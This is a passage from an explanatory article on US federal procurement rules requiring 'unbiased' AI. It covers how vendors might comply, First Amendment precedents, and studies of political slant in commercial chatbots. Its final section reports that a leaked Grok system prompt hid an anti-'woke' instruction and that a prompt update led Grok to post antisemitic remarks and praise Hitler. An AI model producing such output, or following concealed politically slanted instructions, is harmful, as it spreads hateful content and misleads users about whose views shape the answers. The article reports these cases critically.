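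The government products differ from the public ones mostly in hosting. Only Anthropic launched a product whose model differed from the public one for all its users, in June 2025, before Trump signed the order. It adapted Claude to work with classified information, not to give different political answers. None of the four announcements described a separate system prompt, but one could still exist.

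Many federal workers didn't even need a special edition. OpenAI's $1 deal gave agencies ChatGPT Enterprise, the product it sells to businesses.

Outsiders can't easily check what has changed since. Hickok complained in March 2026 that the public has no insight into what "government versions" contain. The website of USAi, a federal platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models, did not show which OpenAI or xAI models it offered. The government had said the platform had no guardrails "beyond those provided by our model providers", so agencies using it apparently relied on the vendors' settings without adding controls of their own to make the models neutral.

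The cost of a separate federal version depends on which part of the product the vendor changes. Secure hosting is expensive because the vendor has to pass federal security reviews, but it doesn't affect how the model answers political questions. Given the same instructions, a model will discuss abortion in much the same way on a classified server as on a public one.

Rozenshtein expects companies to make their changes in the system prompt, because they can sell different prompts to different customers at fairly low cost.

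The base model, produced by the first stage of training on bulk text, is at the other extreme. Rozenshtein, who stressed that he isn't an engineer, doubted that companies would alter it for the government. They train it on so much text that removing a particular set of ideas is very hard, and his understanding was that large models trained on similar material tend to end up similar anyway.

He passes too quickly over post-training, which lies between the two. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher who took part in the same discussion, said she had seen people locate the free-speech concerns there. Developers can use post-training to shift a model's political manner with far less data than base training needs, but they then have another set of weights to maintain. The extra work may be worthwhile for a large defense customer, but it is a poor bargain for an agency that pays $1.

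The one-model argument is therefore much weaker than it first appears. Even under the Energy Department's strict terms, a vendor may be able to correct a bias by changing the configuration, without retraining the model. The argument still holds where a prompt can't remove the tendency an agency objects to and the contract is too small to justify separate training. A company might also prefer to give everyone the same answers rather than explain why its chatbot answers federal agencies and the public differently.

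Consumer demand could also change the chatbots sold to the public. If vendors show that they can build neutral, truthful models for agencies, Rozenshtein expects other customers to ask why only the government gets them. A change made to meet that demand would be harder to call coercion.

### Complying by disclosure

A vendor may not need a separate version, because the neutrality principle allows ideological judgments that the vendor discloses. For example, a company's guidelines might require its chatbot to use whatever pronouns a person asks for, which an official might call ideological. The company could publish the guideline, point the agency to it, and leave the model unchanged.

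Some companies already publish such material. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" stating the values it trains Claude to follow, OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec, and xAI has posted Grok's system prompts. The Council on Criminal Justice, a policy research group, also thought the order seemed to accept transparency in place of proof that a model holds a particular viewpoint or was trained in a particular way. OMB's memo strengthened that reading. The memo resembles the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts and uses the word "woke" only in the order's title, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*.

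Rozenshtein thought that letting companies comply through disclosure made the neutrality rule much weaker. He said the effort would be "largely irrelevant" if companies published their prompts and changed nothing.

Disclosure gives vendors limited protection. It excuses ideological judgments but not factual errors, so it does little for a vendor accused of breaching the truth-seeking principle. Publishing a system prompt doesn't disclose judgments that post-training put into the weights, so a company would have to publish its training guidelines too. The Energy Department wants neutral default answers, and a vendor can't meet that demand by disclosing that its answers lean one way. Disclosure may keep a vendor within the terms of its contract, but an agency that dislikes the disclosed documents can still buy from another vendor.

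### The First Amendment

The First Amendment bars the government from suppressing private speech, but the government may hold its own views and spend money to advance them. Rozenshtein's main authority is *Rust v. Sullivan*, a 5–4 Supreme Court decision from 1991. Under federal rules, family-planning projects that received certain grants could not counsel patients about abortion. The Court upheld the rules because the government was only choosing which activity to fund. Clinics could still offer the counselling if they did so separately and without the grant.

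The parallel with AI is close. The federal edition corresponds to the funded project, and the consumer chatbot to the clinic's other work. The government's position may even be stronger here, because it is buying a tool for its own staff rather than subsidising advice to patients. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor quoted in *Trump's 'anti-woke AI' order*, objected that the order amounts to viewpoint discrimination. That objection would probably defeat a law about what companies may sell to the public, but it is much weaker against a purchasing rule, because a buyer may prefer one viewpoint in what it buys for its own use.

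Contractors keep their own right to speak. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that gave money to fight AIDS abroad only to groups with a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition for American groups because the government may not "leverage funding to regulate speech outside the contours of the program itself". The Center for Democracy & Technology raised this line of cases on the day Trump signed the order.

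Whether the objection succeeds depends on how far the terms affect models sold to the public. If they affect only the federal edition, they define what the government is buying, and *Rust* is the closer precedent. If they also determine what the public's chatbot says, they begin to resemble the AIDS condition. Rozenshtein accepted that "huge spillover effects" would support a First Amendment argument, but he didn't expect any.

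An older case suggests how a court might treat a vendor that says it can afford only one model. Congress had barred public broadcasters that took federal grants from airing editorials. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), the Court struck down the ban, partly because a station that got just 1% of its income from grants could not editorialise even with private money. But the Court added that the ban would have been valid if it had let stations editorialise through separate affiliates. An AI vendor already has a similar option, because it can make a second version of its model. A court might not give the expense much weight, since the clinics in *Rust* also had to pay to keep their activities apart.

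A challenger would have a stronger case against terms that cover how a company trains its shared weights, and could quote Kratsios on "leverage", the word the Court used in the AIDS case. But his remark shows only what one official hoped for, and a court would still look at what the contract required.

The coercion objection doesn't depend on contract terms. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's chief financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it by hinting at lenient treatment for those that did. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed, holding that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing or suppressing speech the officials dislike. Officials may still try to persuade, and courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's tone, power over the target and any hint of consequences.

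By that test, Trump's invitation to "all American companies" is probably persuasion, because he named no consequence. A state attorney general who writes to a company about its chatbot's opinion of the president, as Missouri's did, comes closer to coercion because he can investigate the company. A company could bring a coercion claim even if every federal contract covered only a separate model.

All of these objections depend on a chatbot's answers, or its maker's decisions about them, counting as speech, which isn't settled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as expression, and a developer writing rules for its chatbot is doing something similar. But in May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's chatbot output was speech.

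It is also hard to find someone who can bring a case. Trump's order includes a standard provision that it creates no enforceable rights, so a user can't sue to make an agency drop a biased model, though the provision doesn't prevent a constitutional challenge. Consumers who think official pressure changed their chatbot would have to prove the connection. When Schmitt was Missouri's attorney general, he sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court rejected that case in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not adequately tied their injuries to the officials' actions.

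Vendors could show harm more easily, but Rozenshtein predicted that none would sue a government it hoped to sell to. Anthropic's 2026 lawsuits were not about the Unbiased AI Principles, and it filed them only after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using its products.

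## What tests and company conduct show so far

If the federal rules are reshaping public chatbots, their answers to political questions should have changed since July 2025. Researchers and journalists tested chatbots for political slant before and after that date. The cause of any change is harder to establish, because companies had begun adjusting their models' politics before Trump signed the order. Testers also disagree about what an unslanted answer looks like.

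### What counts as a neutral answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the US should raise tariffs on imported steel. A developer who wants equal treatment would have the chatbot write two paragraphs of the same length, one in favour, about steelworkers' jobs and the need for domestic steel in wartime, and one against, about higher prices for carmakers and builders. A developer who wants the answer to follow the evidence would give more space to the costs, since most studies of the 2018 steel tariffs found that they raised prices for American manufacturers. A cautious developer might have the chatbot decline to discuss it, which would leave the user without the evidence on prices.

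The order seems to call for more than one of these answers. Its truth-seeking principle favours the evidence-led answer, while the phrase "neutral, nonpartisan tools" suggests the one with two equal paragraphs. An official who supports tariffs, as Trump does, could accept every fact in the evidence-led answer and still call it partisan.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no answer avoids this problem, because a centrist position is still a position and silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They think developers can approximate neutrality, though the methods have drawbacks. Refusing to answer treats both sides alike but frustrates users. Presenting every reasonable view is more informative, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and weak claims may look as credible as strong ones.

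In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose measuring neutrality by surveying people on each side of an issue about whether they approve of an answer. They discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other, then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. In an invented case, 80% of tariff supporters and 40% of opponents approve of answer A, 65% of each group approve of B, and 50% of each approve of C. C is discarded because both groups approve of B more, and B is more neutral than A because the two groups approve of it equally. The researchers apply this method to disputes about values, where it makes most sense. Approval doesn't show whether an answer is true, so a falsehood that flattered both sides would score well.

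Testers can measure part of what the truth-seeking principle requires. They can check dates, figures and quotations against records, or ask questions that nobody can yet answer and count how often a model guesses. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also reported that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that figure is hard to interpret because it mixes factual errors with matters of judgment. The order also requires "objectivity", which testers can't measure in the same way because there is no set of correct answers to compare with.

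In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who studies slant in chatbots, criticized the administration's mandate for not yet explaining how to define or measure ideological bias. The OMB memo later gave one example of a test and left the choice of test to vendors and agencies.

### How testers look for slant

The simplest test is to give a chatbot a political quiz written for people and place its answers on a left–right scale. Quizzes are easy to run and repeat, but they force the model to choose among fixed answers, which users rarely do, and the middle of the scale isn't necessarily neutral. Results also depend heavily on the quiz. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested 66 models on Swiss politics. On Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, the models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens.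 On questions from actual referendums, they moved toward the centre parties, and two models voted no regardless of the proposal's political direction.

Paired prompts come closer to ordinary use. The tester asks a model to do the same task for opposing sides, such as writing one essay for the Democrats' health policy and another for the Republicans', and compares the results. This catches a model that writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. It can miss a model that argues both cases well on request but recommends the same side whenever a user asks for advice.

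Another AI model usually grades the answers, and graders differ in what they emphasize. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* found that Claude gave more weight than GPT-5 to whether the two answers matched in substance and quality.

Other researchers ask members of the public to rate the answers. If Democrats and Republicans both see a slant, a company can't easily dismiss the finding as one party's complaint. But ratings measure perceived slant, and Hall himself warns that what users consider neutral may be factually wrong. Large surveys are also too expensive to repeat for every new model.

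### Two studies that used the same questions

In May 2025, two months before the order, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, with Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford, published the largest early study of this kind. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, comparing them side by side without knowing which model had written them. On 18 of the 30 questions, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans saw a slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw one in seven companies' models.

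Users perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's. Their ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. They rated the models from xAI, which Elon Musk founded partly as an answer to "woke" AI, as the second most left-leaning.

When Westwood's team also told the models to take a neutral stance, users saw less slant, trusted the answers more and were more willing to use the models. So a short instruction can do much of what an agency might want without retraining, as the order's defenders suppose. The finding also gives companies a commercial reason to make their public chatbots more neutral, whatever the government buys.

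The Washington Post put the same 30 questions to newer models and published its results on June 24, 2026. A reporter sorted the answers by whether they contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The table combines figures from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

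| Model | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab, a right-wing social network) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Mediaite called Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced", but only Gemini usually gave both sides of each question. Grok's left-wing and right-wing answers roughly offset each other, but nearly three-quarters of its answers took one side, so a user who asks it a single question will probably get a one-sided answer.

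Gemini's approach has its own oddities. It was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory.

The Post limited each answer to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second view. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, found similar results with the Post's instructions and very different ones without them. The last row of the table includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

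| Test conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| None of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions, live party disputes only | 16% | 0% |

The replication still found some evidence that GPT-5.5 leans left. Two AI judges scored the answers on those live disputes for overall leaning, including how each answer weighed the evidence and what it recommended. They placed 67% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre, though only about 11% were solidly left. They judged 81% of Claude's answers even-handed. Because the judges were models from OpenAI and Anthropic, human raters from both parties need to check these figures.

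The companies also objected to the Post's test. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use Claude. The Post accessed the models through the developer interface and used its own system prompt, so it did not test the ChatGPT or Claude apps with their makers' instructions.

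The two studies can't be used to measure change over time because their methods differed. Westwood's team allowed longer answers and asked thousands of people how slanted they seemed, while the Post counted the arguments in very short answers. DeepSeek went from near neutral in the first study to 70% left-only in the second, but it's unclear how much of that difference comes from the model and how much from the method. The ranking of the companies is more informative because OpenAI's models were the most slanted and Google's the least in both studies. Measuring change would require running old and new models through the same test under the same settings.

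The Post's test also came too early to judge the rules in their present form. Trump had signed the order eleven months earlier and OMB had issued its memo, but the GSA clause did not take effect until nearly four months after the test.

Other tests had similar results, except for Grok. Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 disputed issues. Liberals approved of the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick more than conservatives did, while Grok 4.1's lean varied by issue. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that none except Grok had changed significantly in response to the shift in Washington. The Claude model it tested dated from May 2025, so the test probably could not have detected an effect of the OMB memo.

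### What the companies did

Stray and colleagues write that AI companies "have reacted" to the order by tuning their models against neutrality tests, and they cite OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The companies' own accounts give little evidence that the order prompted this tuning.

Meta began trying to reduce political slant in its models before there was an order. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that all leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and it blamed the text available on the internet. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on such topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and gave strongly slanted answers half as often. These changes reached the public through Meta's assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, which used Llama 4.

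Experts told Axios that Meta seemed to be catering to the right's campaign against "woke" AI (*Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows*, 2025). In August 2025 Meta also took on the conservative activist Robby Starbuck as a consultant on political bias, as part of settling a lawsuit in which he accused its chatbot of defaming him (Fox Business, *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*). No federal contract required Meta to give him that role.

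In October 2025, OpenAI published its own evaluation of ChatGPT, its consumer product, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. The test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checked the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as ChatGPT's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models.

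OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of bias, but that figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. The company cited users' trust as its reason for the work and did not mention the federal rules. It had released GPT-5 two weeks after Trump signed the order, so the order can hardly have influenced much of the model's training.

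Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) reports a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, despite Meta's claims that Llama 4 was politically balanced. The test conditions differed slightly, because Anthropic tested GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts and the others with them. A model can also score high without usually acknowledging opposing views, as Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 35% of its answers.

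The clearest documented change to a public chatbot after the order is Anthropic's rewrite of its consumer app's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and loaded terms. It doesn't look like an attempt to satisfy a purchasing rule, because customers who build on Claude through the developer interface don't have to follow those standards, and an agency's version might not include them.

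Anthropic said its reason was fairness to users and that it had trained Claude for even-handedness since early 2024. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, presented the announcement in the context of the White House's attacks on the company. Fortune later corrected the article because it misdescribed when and why the training began. The attacks may still have influenced when Anthropic published its results and how prominently.

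A Google spokeswoman described Gemini as built for balance between ideologies, according to Schaul, but she was speaking about the product in general and did not give the federal rules as a reason. Users had already rated Google's models the least slanted in May 2025, so Gemini's caution on politics evidently predates the order.

None of the four companies gave the rules as a reason, but this is only weak evidence that the rules had no influence, because a company that changed its public chatbot to please the government would have little to gain by announcing it. The timing is stronger evidence. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that technology companies were adjusting their policies to answer Republican complaints even before Trump signed the order, so he may have reinforced a change already under way. The OMB memo also gives vendors a new use for bias tests, since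 agencies can now ask to see them.

### Grok

Grok's politics have shifted more visibly than those of any other public chatbot, and Musk's wishes explain the shift better than any federal rule. He promotes Grok as "truth-seeking", the same term Trump chose for the order's first principle. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) cites a leaked Grok system prompt containing the instruction to "avoid any answers that are woke". A hidden instruction like this is close to what the neutrality principle forbids, because it builds in a political judgment that the user can't see.

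In July 2025, about two weeks before Trump signed the order, xAI updated Grok to be less "politically correct". Grok then posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed instructions that had been live for about 16 hours. The instructions told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending the politically correct, and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI said the underlying model was not at fault. The Decoder puts more of the blame on xAI's neglect of safeguards and on users who goaded the chatbot.

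If xAI's account is right, a few lines of prompt text made a public chatbot start praising Hitler, and deleting them stopped it. An agency therefore could not rely on a single test, because a vendor can change the prompt the next day.

Grok's later answers suggest more selective tuning. In the Post's test, it leaned left on many subjects but gave only the right-leaning position on transgender rights, which The Decoder notes is also Musk's position. The Decoder suspects that someone intervened on particular topics, and thinks Grok otherwise resembles its rivals because it learned from the same data or even from their outputs.

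The government kept buying from xAI after the antisemitic posts. The Pentagon announced its agreement with the company less than a week later, and GSA's deal followed in September. That month, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to question the Pentagon agreement, citing Grok's offensive and inaccurate output. The advocacy groups that warned OMB about Grok also asked for a ban on its federal use. In January 2026, Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks.

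Both deals predate the OMB memo, so the new contract terms did not automatically cover them, though agencies could have added the terms later. Grok would have been an easy first case because its output in May 2025 had cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. That is an error of historical fact, which an agency could identify under the truth-seeking principle without deciding what neutrality means. As of early December 2026, no agency had publicly said that it had tested Grok against either principle or asked xAI to correct it.
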